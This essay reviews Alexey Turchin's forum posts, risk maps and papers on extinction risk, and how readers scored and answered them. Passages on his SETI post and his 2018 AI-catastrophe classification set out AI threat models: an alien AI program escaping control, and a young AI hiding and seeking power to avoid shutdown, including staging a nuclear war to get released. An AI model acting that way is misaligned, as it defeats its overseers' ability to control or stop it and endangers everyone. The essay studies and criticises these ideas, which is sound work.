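# Alexey Turchin's posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and how readers received them

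## Turchin's start on the forums, and how posts are scored there

Alexey Turchin is a Russian researcher who studies how humanity might die out. For more than a decade he has posted in English on two public forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He draws one-page charts, which he calls maps, in which he tries to list every risk or remedy on a subject. He also posts speculative pieces on artificial intelligence, simulated worlds and the odds of human survival, as well as links to his journal papers.

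The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, in 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, serves a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Anyone can read both forums, and registered users can post, comment and vote. The EA Forum's *How to use the Forum* allows posts that range from quick ideas to polished research. A link post is a short post that links to a text on another site, such as a journal paper.

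Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net total is called karma. Users also earn karma from votes on what they write. On LessWrong, as jimrandomh and other users explain, an ordinary vote moves the score by one point, or by two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A reader can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, worth from 1 point for a newcomer to 16 for someone with 500,000 karma. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same weights. If ten newcomers vote a post up and one reader with 10,000 karma strongly votes it down, the post is left with one point. A score can also exceed the number of votes, as with a 2024 post by avturchin on lucid dreaming, which has 81 points from 47 votes.

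Turchin's current LessWrong account had 4,456 karma in October 2025. That total excludes whatever he earned under the older name "turchin", which he was using there in 2013. On the EA Forum, where his username is also "turchin", he had 588 karma and 165 comments in January 2026. According to the forums' tables, his strong vote is worth 7 points on LessWrong and 5 on the EA Forum.

Karma measures how much readers approve of a post, not whether it is true. It also affects who sees the post, because newer and higher-scoring posts appear nearer the top of the front page. The EA Forum's voting norms ask readers not to upvote a post because they like its author, and not to strong-downvote one because they disagree with it. But votes are generally private, even from the administrators, so the norms rely on readers to follow them voluntarily. Readers vote on agreement separately, and according to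 the EA Forum's user manual, those votes don't affect karma.

To check how far high scores could be trusted, the pseudonymous user technicalities (2022), in *Norms and features for the Forum*, took a random sample of 20 high-karma posts and guessed that about 30 per cent of such posts had significant flaws in their reasoning, with a range of 10 to 50 per cent. One person's reading of 20 posts is weak evidence, though the result is in the expected direction. A low score doesn't show that a post is wrong either, since people mark posts down for being long, ugly or off topic.

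### The Russian book and the geologist

Turchin first listed risks in Russian. In 2008 he was working on *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, a book about the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century. The Lifeboat Foundation's page *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, written while he was still working on the book, describes him as an active member of the Russian Transhumanist Movement and a student at Moscow State University, where he had studied physics and art history. The foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, also credits him with all the Russian translations on its site.

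The texts he chose suited the catalogue he was about to write. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), Yudkowsky's article on AI as a factor in global risk, and a primer on the Doomsday argument, which holds that our position among all the observers who will ever live makes an early end of humanity more probable. Turchin later returned to all three subjects in English.

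Turchin recalls taking the book to a geologist friend for review. They discussed a speculative project that another researcher had already criticised in print as a danger to all life, and the friend mentioned that his institute had designed a cheaper version but had no money to build it. Turchin said it would be wise never to try, because he thought it could become a doomsday weapon and be used to blackmail the whole world.

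He was most surprised by how easily he had found out. His friend did not work on extinction risks and had not fully recognised the project as one. Turchin reasoned that if somebody in his own small circle knew of a way to destroy humanity that was not on any list, scientists in other fields must know of many more.

The inference is fair, but it rests on one conversation and on Turchin's own judgement that the project was both workable and deadly. Anyone who collects risks this way will also collect false alarms, which Turchin seems to have accepted. His list soon reached about 100 items, though he granted that not all of them were really dangerous. He later sorted the list into one of his 2015 charts.

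### Downloading an alien AI

The same worry about unlisted risks lies behind an early LessWrong post, which Turchin published on 15 March 2013. *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* argues that astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) could cause human extinction just by listening for alien signals. *Is SETI dangerous?* (Turchin, 2008) had already made this argument on a Russian literary site, in largely the same sentences but rougher English. The 2013 text still mentions "the current economic crisis of 2008-2010".

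Turchin did not claim to have invented the idea. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had used it in fiction, the roboticist Hans Moravec had described it in 1988, and Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, had proposed decontaminating alien signals before anyone handled them. Turchin had translated Carrigan's article into Russian. His own contribution was to work through the scenario in 15 steps, which can be summarized as three stages.

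Aliens send a computer program by radio. They build a beacon that astronomers could not mistake for a natural object, and next to it a weaker radio source that repeats a string of ones and zeros. The string encodes pictures line by line, as early television did, with a fixed marker at the end of each line. The pictures show radio parts beside symbols for them, because the senders assume that anyone who can receive the signal already knows such parts. The senders can then use the symbols to draw the circuit of a very simple computer, which humans need not build because any modern computer can simulate it. The rest of the message contains the program, which is an artificial intelligence, and bait such as free medicine, power over rivals or protection from an enemy.

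Turchin puts less weight on the bait than on the number of people who could get the message. Once people know where the signal comes from, he argues, every government will fear that another has read it first, and a promise not to run the program will look like a trick. If tens of thousands of people have the code, somebody will run it out of curiosity.

The program escapes human control and turns the matter of the solar system into a transmitter that sends the same message onward. Turchin thinks such messages would crowd out harmless ones, as a virus outbreeds everything else in a body. Earth spends about a millionth of its resources on SETI, he says, while an infected civilisation would spend tens of per cent on sending, so it would be as loud as a million healthy ones. The arithmetic is loose, because tens of per cent is some hundreds of thousands of times a millionth, and Earth's millionth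 goes to listening, not sending. The selection effect doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it does require at least one such message to have succeeded somewhere.

Turchin then multiplied six probabilities, which he called subjective.

| What has to be true | Turchin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Alien civilisations exist within radio range | 10% |
| The attack is technically possible | 90% |
| Civilisations that could have carried it out exist where their signals can reach us | 50% |
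| We find the signal while we are still vulnerable, a period of about 20 years | 50% |
| The attack succeeds | 90% |
| It kills everyone | 80% |

The product is 1.62 per cent, which Turchin rounded to about 1 per cent for this century and described as accurate to an order of magnitude. The estimate depends almost entirely on the top row, where he put 10 per cent. In the same post he says that we are probably alone in the visible universe. A reader who gave that more weight and used 0.1 per cent instead would get 0.016 per cent.

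He also answered objections in advance, some of them well. One objection was that a superior civilisation could no more talk to us than we can talk to ants. He replied that deceiving a creature does not require conversing with it, and gave the example of a student who got rid of a garden watchman who always wore a green jersey by training bees to attack a green board. The objection he called the most serious was that an advanced civilisation could fill a galaxy with self-copying robots, which would be more reliable than radio. He conceded that this made the attack worthwhile only across very large distances, and made the danger much less likely.

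One of his defences is less satisfactory. He wrote that a single hole proves a system unsafe, while proving it safe means closing every hole, so an error in his scenario would not show that SETI was safe. He added that he was only "a man with an IQ of 120" who had thought about it for a month, and that aliens could do better. All this is true, but it leaves a critic with nothing to refute, because even if the 15 steps fail, some unknown better plan could take their place.

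### What readers made of it

The post has 22 points and 99 comments. Among the fifty highest-scoring LessWrong posts from that month, it ranked thirty-first by score but joint eighth by number of comments.

Most of the argument was about the robot probes. The first commenter thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would already be spreading at nearly the speed of light, so its probes would be the first sign of it. The essayist gwern, in a comment that earned 19 points, wrote that a radio message works only on a civilisation in a narrow window of its development and does nothing to the billions of dead planets, whereas a probe can make use of any system. Turchin replied that probes travelling at 80 per cent of light speed cover only 0.512 (0.8 cubed) of the volume that a signal covers in the same time, which makes the signal about twice as effective. Another user, Tenoke, rightly called this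 quite an overstatement. Doubling the volume cannot make up for gwern's point unless about half of all systems hold somebody who is listening.

Turchin's better reply, in the same comment, was that probes would probably destroy any civilisation they reached, so anyone alive to discuss the matter must be living outside the conquered region, however efficient the probes are. Elithrion suggested that a sender could use both a signal and probes, and Kawoomba answered that a signal travelling ahead of the probes would warn every rival that they were coming.

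Other readers doubted that anyone could decode the message. One commenter asked for a universal way of encoding an image that assumed no shared conventions, not even reading from left to right. Luke_A_Somers responded with a made-up alien transmission as a puzzle, and ArisKatsaris worked through enough of it to find mistakes. This is some evidence that such a message can be decoded, though both of them were human and knew the same mathematics. Decius was not persuaded and said he would rather look for a natural cause of the pattern.

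David_Gerard made the bluntest criticism, describing the post's method as "writing a scary story, then being convinced by how scary it is", and said that being unable to prove a thing impossible was no reason to spend effort on it. That comment got 8 points, while ygert's complaint about the post's enormous font got 17, almost as many as gwern's objection. A comment's karma does not necessarily reflect how substantive it is.

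The post had other problems besides its font. Turchin's numbered objections jump from 3 to 7. When a commenter asked about the missing ones, he said they had been lost in translation and that he would add them later, but they are still missing. Bracketed asides by a second writer, Friedlander, interrupt the text, and some are longer than the passages they comment on. Readers had to work to find the argument and, to the forum's credit, several did.

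### From post to paper

A later working draft by Turchin, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, keeps the 1 per cent estimate but adds that if humanity expects to die out soon anyway, it may be reasonable to run the alien program, in case benevolent aliens sent it to save others. The *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published the finished article, *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI*, in 2018, ten years after the first English version.

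The manuscript, *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, is much more orderly. Turchin now states in the abstract that the attack requires slow interstellar travel and large distances between civilisations, conditions he had raised in 2013 mainly when answering objections. The IQ remark is gone, and the abstract no longer gives a percentage. He also proposes practical measures, which are to keep a signal's existence, content and source secret, run no alien programs, jam dangerous transmissions, and wait until humanity has its own AI. He reports that the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak knew of the risk and did not consider it serious.

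The question remained open after peer review. In an EA Forum thread, *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, a commenter called the scenario "pretty implausible but not totally out of the question". SETI researchers have since drafted a declaration that calls for "safe, reliable and resilient handling of data", according to Supercluster, but that passage is about storing and archiving evidence, not the secrecy Turchin wanted.

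Matthew Barnett's later post on the same idea, the risks from SETI, has 133 points on LessWrong's *Extraterrestrial Life* page, six times the score of Turchin's post. The comparison is rough, because LessWrong introduced weighted votes only after 2013. Barnett also wrote a different kind of post, which set out the arguments on each side and declined to reach a conclusion. Turchin commented that he was happy to see the idea gaining traction. A more recent post, *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, credits Turchin and reverses his scenario. In it, the hostile program comes from Earth, and the proposal is to warn aliens about it.

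## The risk maps of 2015 to 2017 and the comments they drew

From June 2015, Turchin posted his lists on LessWrong as maps. Each is a PDF crowded with text boxes arranged in columns or along two axes. In the accompanying post, he explains the map and usually asks readers what is missing. Most of the maps cover ways humanity could die out or survive, but he also mapped other subjects, including female beauty, which he presents as a signal from woman to man.

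Turchin sometimes started from other people's categories. *AGI safety solutions map* grew out of a 2013 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposals for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at any intellectual task. The survey's categories were social, external and internal constraints. Turchin had meant only to illustrate the survey, but as he worked he added categories for using one AI to make another safe, for solutions with several levels, and for requirements that any safety theory must meet. He also separated complex solutions from simple ones, which he said we already know how to carry out, such as "do not create any AI".

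He then published the chart, incorporated suggestions and published it again. He wrote in *A Map*, his post on how AI could fail, that by July 2015 this process had almost doubled the information in his earlier maps.

### Fifty dollars for a new idea

In *Roadmap*, Turchin (2015) offered 50 dollars to anyone who could suggest a way of preventing human extinction that was not already on his chart. He called this an experiment in "reverse crowdfunding". He set aside 500 dollars for prizes and kept the contest open until the end of the year. Ideas had to be new, rational and consistent with modern science, and he was the only judge.

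The chart lists a series of plans from top to bottom, each to be used if the one before it fails, and shows time from left to right. In *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, a longer explanation for the EA Forum, Turchin estimated how likely each plan was to work.

| Plan | What it involves | Turchin's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A1.1 | International, centralised control of risks | 10% |
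| A1.2 | Decentralised monitoring of risks | 10% |
| A2 | Friendly AI, a powerful AI whose goals are safe for people | 10% |
| A3 | Making civilisation more resilient | 1% |
| A4 | Space colonies | 1% |
| B | Shelters and bunkers to survive the catastrophe | 1% |
| C | Leaving information for future civilisations | 0.001% |
| D | Improbable ideas, such as rescue by aliens | 0.001% |

Each figure is the chance that the plan, on its own, would prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. If humanity carried out all the plans and they worked independently, the chance of preventing the catastrophe would be about 29 per cent (1 − 0.9³ × 0.99³). In the same text, Turchin put the risk of a global catastrophe this century at 50 per cent and hoped that the most effective plan would cut it by an order of magnitude, which would require a success rate of about 90 per cent. The combined figure is far lower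 than that, although he expected the plans to help one another.

He also listed "bad plans" that would make things worse, such as deliberately reducing the population. He wrote that even the good plans had their own risks, that nobody knew how to carry them out, and that the question of who would control the Earth was itself a major global risk. He still thought some plan was better than none.

One commenter warned against availability bias, the tendency to judge how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind, and wrote that there were probably more unnoticed risks and plans than known ones. Turchin replied that escaping this bias was the main idea of the roadmap, and that he meant to do it by listing every known idea. A full list helps in part, because a reader who thinks mostly about Mars colonies will at least see treaties and bunkers beside them. But it can't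 include the unknown plans that worried the commenter, and the prizes were a better answer to that concern.

The same comment began by suggesting "resilient" in place of Turchin's "robust", because a robust system keeps working without basic changes, while a resilient one adapts by changing how it works. Turchin accepted the word and promised a prize for it. He also accepted "dramatic social changes" as a heading for several suggestions he had received, from the demise of capitalism to the end of nation states. The two prizes came to 100 dollars, and a user called Romashka had passed on another, which brought the total to 150. The commenter asked him to give the money to charity, and Turchin sent it to the Against Malaria Foundation.

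Strictly speaking, "resilient" shouldn't have won anything, since the prize was meant for a new way of preventing extinction and this was a better name for an old one. The commenter made a more valuable contribution later in the conversation, after Turchin said he could not see how to fix the world's problems without controlling most of it. The commenter found that idea extremely dangerous and asked for a bottom-up approach. Turchin then wondered whether risk control could work without a centre, as bitcoin works without a central bank, with local police and health authorities each watching their own area. He later traced Plan A1.2 to that summer's crowdsourcing and gave it as good a chance as any other plan, though no prize for it appears in the thread.

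Turchin had budgeted for ten awards, paid for with money he had earned by selling art. The comments contain at least a dozen offers of an award, and he said he had already spent the fund twice over. When a commenter suggested two more boxes, one on limiting a catastrophe with vaccines and stockpiles and the other on detecting threats early, Turchin replied that as author of the map he wanted it to include everything, but as owner of the prize fund he had begun to feel differently. The commenter told him not to worry about the money. The chart in *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2017), published two years later, includes both ideas.

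Some readers doubted that prizes were a good way to get ideas. One wrote that money motivates people to do repetitive tasks but has the opposite effect on insight. Another suggested collecting the easy ideas for free before paying for any. Turchin did not respond to the general objection, but he told the second reader that he liked three of that reader's ideas and offered 150 dollars for them. One was to move into a simulated world, which the reader had introduced as "another bad idea" and a possible extinction risk in itself.

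Another commenter admitted to having posted twice without reading the whole plan. This person had looked up global catastrophic risk on Wikipedia, thought of solutions and then checked whether they were on the map. The first several were missing, although the map was meant to chart all known ideas. This suggests that the contest did some good, even if it mostly brought in ideas that a new reader could think of quickly.

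### Dates, mining and missing links

The most useful review of the roadmap came from a commenter who called it comprehensive but in need of some polish. The commenter said newcomers would get more from it if most entries linked to papers. Turchin replied that he was writing a 40-to-50-page explanation with links, which he later finished.

The reviewer also thought that parts of Plan A had drifted into things, such as planetary mining, that would be good to have but did not counter any risk. Turchin explained that he had added mining for people who feared that resources would run out, and that he did not believe in space mining without nanotechnology. Including an item for readers he disagreed with makes sense in a catalogue of everyone's opinions but less so in a plan of action, and he wanted the roadmap to be both. The medium-resolution chart of 2017 no longer includes mining.

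The reviewer advised Turchin not to give dates, because AI especially could arrive much sooner or much later than he suggested, and precise years would convey false confidence. Turchin called this point really important and proposed vaguer periods, such as the middle of the century. The reviewer suggested replacing dates with labels such as "immediate" and "distant", which would reflect how many steps had to come first. Turchin had already paid another user, elo, for the idea of numbered steps. His 2017 chart uses numbered steps but still gives dates, with "2025–2050" beside Step 3 and "2050–2100" beside Step 4.

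The same reviewer pointed out a misspelling in an entry that advised people to "prey for help" from the beings running our simulation. Turchin corrected it, but the single word "Prey" remains in a neighbouring box of the 2017 chart, under rescue by non-human intelligence.

The EA Forum discussion of *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks* was better than most of those Turchin paid for. One commenter called the plan "very comprehensive" and recommended adding alternative foods, which people could eat if a catastrophe blocked the sun and which would cost much less than building up food stocks. Turchin agreed and offered half a dozen ideas, including worms, edible fats made from oil, and growing potatoes across all of Russia, which he said could feed 30 billion people. The commenter, who had worked on a book about the subject, responded to each idea. He or she said, for example, that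 worms would lose more calories to other organisms than some alternatives would, and that the potatoes might not survive the ultraviolet light after a nuclear war had damaged the ozone layer.

He later reworked the material as a journal article, *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*.

### A periodic table of extinction

While the contest was running, Turchin told readers that a companion chart of more than 100 risks was ready. He posted this typology on 23 June 2015. He had begun the list after the conversation with his geologist friend, and now sorted the risks by their basic mechanism and the historical epoch in which each could happen. He took the epochs from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's model of the future, in which technology grows exponentially and produces extremely powerful inventions around the middle of this century. He also graded the risks as main, possible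 or hypothetical.

Turchin compared the result to the periodic table and hoped it would help to predict new risks. Dmitri Mendeleev could predict undiscovered elements from the gaps in his table because the properties of elements recur in a regular pattern. Turchin chose his rows and columns himself, so researchers can usefully look for risks that fit the empty cells, but they can't predict that every cell has one.

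This time he offered no prizes. He said that prizes had improved the roadmap, but that for this map they might encourage people to be too creative in thinking up new risks. He asked readers to message him privately with any idea that was too dangerous to publish. If even mentioning an idea might make extinction more likely, he asked them to tell him only that it existed. This precaution was sensible, although it meant that nobody could check those risks.

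A commenter objected that the map mixed human extinction with the collapse of civilisation. Resource depletion, for instance, could cause a collapse but could not kill everyone. The map also included things that merely sounded bad, such as fascism, and one outcome the commenter would have welcomed, but it left out voluntary extinction. Turchin replied that he wanted to show only extinction risks, but that collapse and dangerous belief systems made extinction more probable. He promised to move such items to a separate line at the bottom, as "second level risks". He thus largely conceded the criticism, but his rule would still admit almost anything, since most bad events make extinction at least slightly more likely.

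Another reader liked how systematic and complete the map was, despite some redundant or contrived examples, and asked where the probabilities for 2030 and 2050 came from. Turchin said they were "more or less arbitrary". He argued that extinction is a unique event that nobody would be left to observe, so a probability could only show how heavily he would bet on each scenario. He had picked numbers to show that the risks were high and growing and totalled about 50 per cent, in line with earlier authors such as the astronomer Martin Rees. Because he started from the 50 per cent figure, the table isn't evidence for it. Rees's even odds were also for our present civilisation surviving the century, which mixes collapse with extinction, as the first commenter had complained.

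Turchin's post *A map causal structure of a global catastrophe* presented another chart, meant to show how one event might lead to another on the way to a disaster. A commenter told him that "such massive nests of arrows rarely accompany good positions", and asked whether he would find the chart convincing if somebody who wanted everyone to live like the Amish had drawn it, with boxes that read "reject technology" and "turn to god". Turchin replied that any map or article rests on many assumptions and that he could not display them all and keep the chart readable. He is right, but an article has more room than a chart to argue for its assumptions, and he said himself that each arrow needed a whole page of explanation.

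The commenter was also surprised that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, led to a box labelled "agent becomes malicious". Turchin explained that the collider might create a small black hole, which would become "malicious" if it began to swallow matter and grow, but the chart itself did not give this reasoning.

### The AI that stops

In the third map, on AI failures, Turchin sorted the dangers by when they would happen. An AI might cause extinction before it began to improve itself, which he thought unlikely, or while it was improving rapidly and breaking out of its confinement. It might also cause extinction after taking over the world, if its goals were hostile or subtly flawed. He took most of the entries from Yudkowsky's article on AI and global risk, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel's blog and a Russian blog called hitthelimit.

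Goertzel had argued that an AI would probably acquire bad goals before it became clever enough to hide them, which would give people a short time to notice. Turchin made a good objection in *A Map*. Many goals look harmless until somebody pursues them on a large scale, so people might see nothing bad during that time. He wrote that a thousand paperclips are useful, a trillion are useless, and 10 to the power of 30 are an existential risk.

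One entry on the map, which Turchin adapted from the blogger hitthelimit, is an AI that halts. The argument is that an AI improving itself becomes so good at optimisation that it can solve a problem of any complexity in a finite time. It can therefore achieve any set of goals in a finite time, and will then stop. The blogger thought this might explain why we see no alien civilisations, but Turchin did not think it was the complete explanation.

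Turchin himself raised the obvious objection that many goals have no end. An AI assigned to protect people, for example, would never finish. He answered that the AI might find a way to ensure its goal would still be met after it stopped. He also imagined an AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. If it came to believe that everything possible already exists, it would conclude that the number of paperclips was infinite and unchangeable, so it might halt. He admitted that this argument was simplistic and that someone could disprove it.

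The argument is weak at an earlier step, because greater speed does not make every problem solvable. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer, however fast, can work out for every program whether it will ever stop. Turchin mentioned this problem, but only to say that he thought the question of when an AI would halt was just as complex.

In a second version, the AI could stop before finishing its task. Turchin argued that no one can work out what they ought to do from facts alone, because "is" and "ought" are different kinds of statement. People get from one to the other through pain, instincts and emotions, which evolution gave them and which they can't reason away. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such protection. Once it saw that its goals were arbitrary, it might decide that the best way to optimise a meaningless task was to stop doing it, and simplify its goals to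 nothing.

But if no fact can give an AI a reason to act, then the fact that its goals are arbitrary can't give it a reason to stop. An AI that wanted paperclips would refuse to delete that goal, because deleting it would lead to fewer paperclips. It would halt only if it already cared whether its goals had some deeper justification, or if a design fault let it succeed by emptying its task list. Such a fault is plausible, but it is an engineering problem, not a philosophical discovery that every advanced AI must make.

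The comments hardly discussed any of this. One reader pointed out that even a friendly AI could cause a disaster if it halted while controlling all the robots. That is the best reason for including the entry, since it isn't otherwise clear how an AI that stops could kill everyone. Another reader told Turchin that he had misspelt "alien", and he corrected it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished the text in slightly better English.

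### Scores, and two sets of readers

The 2015 maps all scored within a narrow range, from 10 to 21 points, according to GreaterWrong, a site that shows LessWrong's posts in a different layout. The roadmap has 18 points, the typology and the map of AI failures have 15 each, and the maps of AI safety solutions and of life extension have 14 each. Turchin's map of the Doomsday argument has 11, as does one on recording enough about yourself for a future AI to resurrect you, and a map of simulations has 10. His roadmap to immortality has the highest score, 21.

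These were respectable scores at the time. On a GreaterWrong page of fifty posts from 6 to 16 July 2015, the map of AI failures ranks in the top quarter by score, although about 15 of the others are meetup notices. The top post, Stuart Armstrong's collection of examples of AIs behaving badly, has 41 points.

The number of comments varied far more. The roadmap has 88 comments, the map of safety solutions 7 and the map of AI failures 4. The prizes probably account for much of the difference, though the roadmap also came first, when the format was new. The prizes do not seem to have affected the score much. A December post on levels of catastrophe, from mild to extinction, has 19 comments and, according to GreaterWrong, only 7 points.

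In 2016 Turchin posted the same map on both forums, which allows a small comparison of their readers. It covers the organisations, websites and people working to prevent existential risks. He knew of three earlier lists and thought Andrew Critch's the most beautiful and useful, but Critch had left out groups with a different view of the risks. *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources*, the EA Forum version, is unusually pointed. It says that small organisations court the large ones and ignore each other, and that each seems to want to be the only one to present the solution. Turchin also thought the field lacked a journal, a wiki and a united forum for public discussion.

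The EA Forum version has 9 points and 7 comments. Someone from the Global Priorities Project said it had merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism. Others thanked Turchin for a great map and corrected the spelling of half a dozen names. One explained that the Foundational Research Institute worked on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, which is related to existential risk but not the same. Turchin promised to update the map immediately.

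GreaterWrong (2016) lists Turchin's LessWrong post *The map of organizations, sites and people involved in x-risks prevention* with 11 points. The only comment there began "Wow" and ended with a sort of haiku about AI risk, climate change and antidepressants. A single map is weak evidence about two communities, but the EA Forum had readers who worked at the organisations on the map or knew them well, and they could tell him what he had got wrong. Nobody on either forum responded to his complaint that small groups ignored each other.

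## Papers and link posts from 2018 to 2022, and who used his classifications

In 2016 Turchin complained that people who study extinction risks had no journal. He later published in the journals of other fields, usually with a co-author, and several of the papers developed from his maps. The map of AI failures became an article in *AI & Society*, and the prevention roadmap became one in *Human Prospect*. After making a map of shelters, he wrote papers on submarines and islands for *Futures* and *Foresight*. He then announced the papers on the forums where he had first posted the maps.

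### A table of AI catastrophes

Turchin wrote the most ambitious of these papers with David Denkenberger, a researcher who also works on how to feed people after a global disaster. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes several dozen ways AI could wipe out humanity or end civilisation. Turchin and Denkenberger found a much wider range of dangers than the two they thought public debate had settled on, which were that AI would take people's jobs or that a superintelligent AI would pursue some pointless goal, such as making paperclips, at everyone's expense.

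They sort the dangers by two variables. The first is how powerful the AI is. They expect AI to grow more powerful over time, so its power also indicates roughly how long people have to prepare. The second is whose action causes the catastrophe, which indicates where to aim prevention. Stopping a careless programmer requires different measures from stopping a doomsday cult, a company that puts profit before safety, an arms race, or an AI with goals of its own.

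The scale of power has three main levels. Narrow AI does particular tasks, such as playing games or driving cars. Young AI is somewhat smarter than most people and has begun to improve itself, but its makers could still stop it. Mature AI has taken over the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy. Turchin and Denkenberger divide these levels into eight rows of a table, with ten columns for causes. Here are six of the entries.

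| Level of AI | Cause | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: robots and drones with limited intelligence | Human error | Someone gives a robot army the wrong command |
| Narrow: robots and drones with limited intelligence | The AI's own errors and bugs | Ransomware improves itself |
| Young: turned against its makers but still confined | AI that does not share human values | The AI stages a catastrophe in order to escape |
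| Mature: in control of the Earth | AI that misreads human values | Told to maximise smiles, the AI fills the universe with pictures of them |
| Mature: in control of the Earth | Several agents interacting | Two AIs fight a cold war |
| Mature: spread through the galaxy | Several agents interacting | An alien AI attacks |

The ransomware would keep its takings in cryptocurrency, then pay people to install it on other people's computers and to write new features for it. This could happen without anyone inventing a general AI. The confined AI might start a nuclear war so that its operators would let it out to get its help.

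The paper's table even has a column for programs that only answer questions. The paper gives an example from the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which an AI recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. The two products activate two genes that are dangerous only in combination. The AI isn't trying to hurt anybody. People had asked it to stop population growth, and this was the best solution it found.

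The paper's main claim is that different types of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. Narrow AI depends on people, so the danger comes mostly from their mistakes and malice. A young AI's owners may switch it off and rivals may overtake it, so whatever its final goals, it must first escape, hide and gain power. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI built to make paperclips and one built to help people would behave almost identically at this stage, although the helpful one might choose a gentler route if that did not put its success at risk. An AI's final goals matter much only once it is mature and free to pursue them.

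This is the best idea in the paper. If it is right, giving an AI good goals would not be enough to make its early life safe. But the paper does not show that anything dominates. That would require comparing probabilities, which is mostly left to future work. The table is useful, but it only shows which catastrophes the authors could think of at each level.

In their one calculation, they guess that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI, that all of them will succeed within two years of one another, and that the successes will be evenly spread. That leaves about seven days between successes (730 ÷ 100). A week might be too short for the first AI to test new versions of itself and take over, in which case several AIs would rise at once and might go to war.

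The result depends on treating all 100 teams as equally serious. In the same passage, the authors count only about ten main players, and with ten the gap is 73 days. The average gap may also be the wrong number, because the gap between the first and second teams is what matters, and one team could be well ahead.

### Gaps in the table, and what came from the map

Only about a third of the table's 80 cells have an entry. Some blanks make sense, since a chess program has no goals of its own that could conflict with ours. It is harder to explain why the column for human error is empty from human-level AI onwards, because the authors say that mistakes in programming an AI's goals may count as human error.

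A few entries are in odd places. The table lists "AI uses human atoms as material" under an AI that is still hiding on the Internet, but the text discusses killing people for materials under AIs that have already taken over, and describes it as less likely than people used to believe. Unemployment also has a cell, although the introduction rules it out of scope. A reader of the 2015 typology of risks had similarly complained that it included things that could not kill everyone.

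The abstract of the 2018 paper repeats the stages from Turchin's *A Map* almost word for word. The paper adds columns for causes and an emphasis on early dangers. In 2015 Turchin called extinction before self-improvement unlikely. Three years later he and Denkenberger found it "especially worrying" that researchers neglected computer viruses with narrow AI, because these could come sooner and because aligning advanced AI with human values would not stop them.

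They say a virus that hit only one kind of target, such as cars or home robots, would probably not cause extinction. Extinction would require many viruses to strike at once, or one to adapt to nearly every computerised system. They also left out some targets to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

The authors kept the possibility that an AI halts, one of the stranger entries on the map, but now consider it unlikely. They are wrong to write that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. That does not follow from Turing's proof, because programmers can prove that many particular programs stop.

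### Plans that end in surveillance

*Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, also from 2018, is the companion paper on remedies. Turchin divides each of his plans, which range from preventing a catastrophe to leaving records for a later civilisation, into the same five steps. People must understand the risk, raise money and support, use existing technology, use more advanced technology when it arrives, and finally make civilisation almost indestructible. He recommends starting with simple versions of each project, which cost less and protect people for longer. In their study of submarines as refuges, he and Brian Patrick Green identified eight stages, costing from one million to a hundred billion dollars and taking from 5 to 30 years to prepare.

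Turchin treats most of Plan A, preventing the catastrophe, as a matter of control, which means keeping dangerous technologies away from dangerous people. As technology becomes cheaper and more people can use it, control requires closer monitoring. He considers a stronger United Nations, monitoring by citizens, a friendly AI that takes over the world, and a totalitarian world government, which he includes for completeness but does not recommend.

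Turchin concludes that every version of Plan A ends in almost the same outcome, a global control system built on AI and surveillance. This is awkward for his 2015 roadmap, to which he had added decentralised monitoring after a commenter objected to central control. In the paper, that plan also ends in global surveillance, but with a network of AIs instead of a single one. Turchin admits that the best tool for preventing these risks is also the main risk, but he does not resolve this problem.

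### Fewer replies to finished work

Turchin seems to have received fewer comments because he moved from maps to papers. According to *Refuges*, the EA Forum's topic page on shelters and bunkers, his October 2016 map of shelters has 16 points and 9 comments. His April 2017 post on nuclear submarines has 14 points and 4 comments. In September 2018 he posted a link to the islands paper on both forums, and the EA Forum copy has 9 points and no comments. Three posts cannot prove much, but the reason is probably that a finished paper leaves readers little to add. With the maps, he had asked them what was missing and sometimes paid them for the answer.

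Turchin also began to report news with *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019* (Turchin, 2019), which was meant to cover three months of events in Russia relevant to global catastrophes. He justified the newsletter by arguing that Russia combines advanced technology with poor management, a high tolerance for risk and a wish to catch up with the West and China in weapons. He put its rate of air and car accidents at ten times that of developed countries. He wrote that most work on preventing extinction happens in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and that even the best policies there may not help if the catastrophe starts somewhere else.

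The last point is good, and Turchin could read sources that most forum users could not. The accident figures are less persuasive. Bad roads and airlines may reflect careless management, but they are weak evidence of whether a country's laboratories or missile forces are likely to cause a global disaster.

The newsletter also appeared on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, which had hosted his early biography. Turchin had announced a new version of his prevention map there the previous December, accompanied by the *Human Prospect* article. He was still making charts, and the papers now provided the long explanations that readers of the early maps had asked for.

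### Do people have values?

In 2019 Turchin argued on LessWrong that "human values" do not exist as a definite object. If he is right, his own table has a problem, because its separate columns for AI that does not share human values and AI that misreads them both depend on such values existing.

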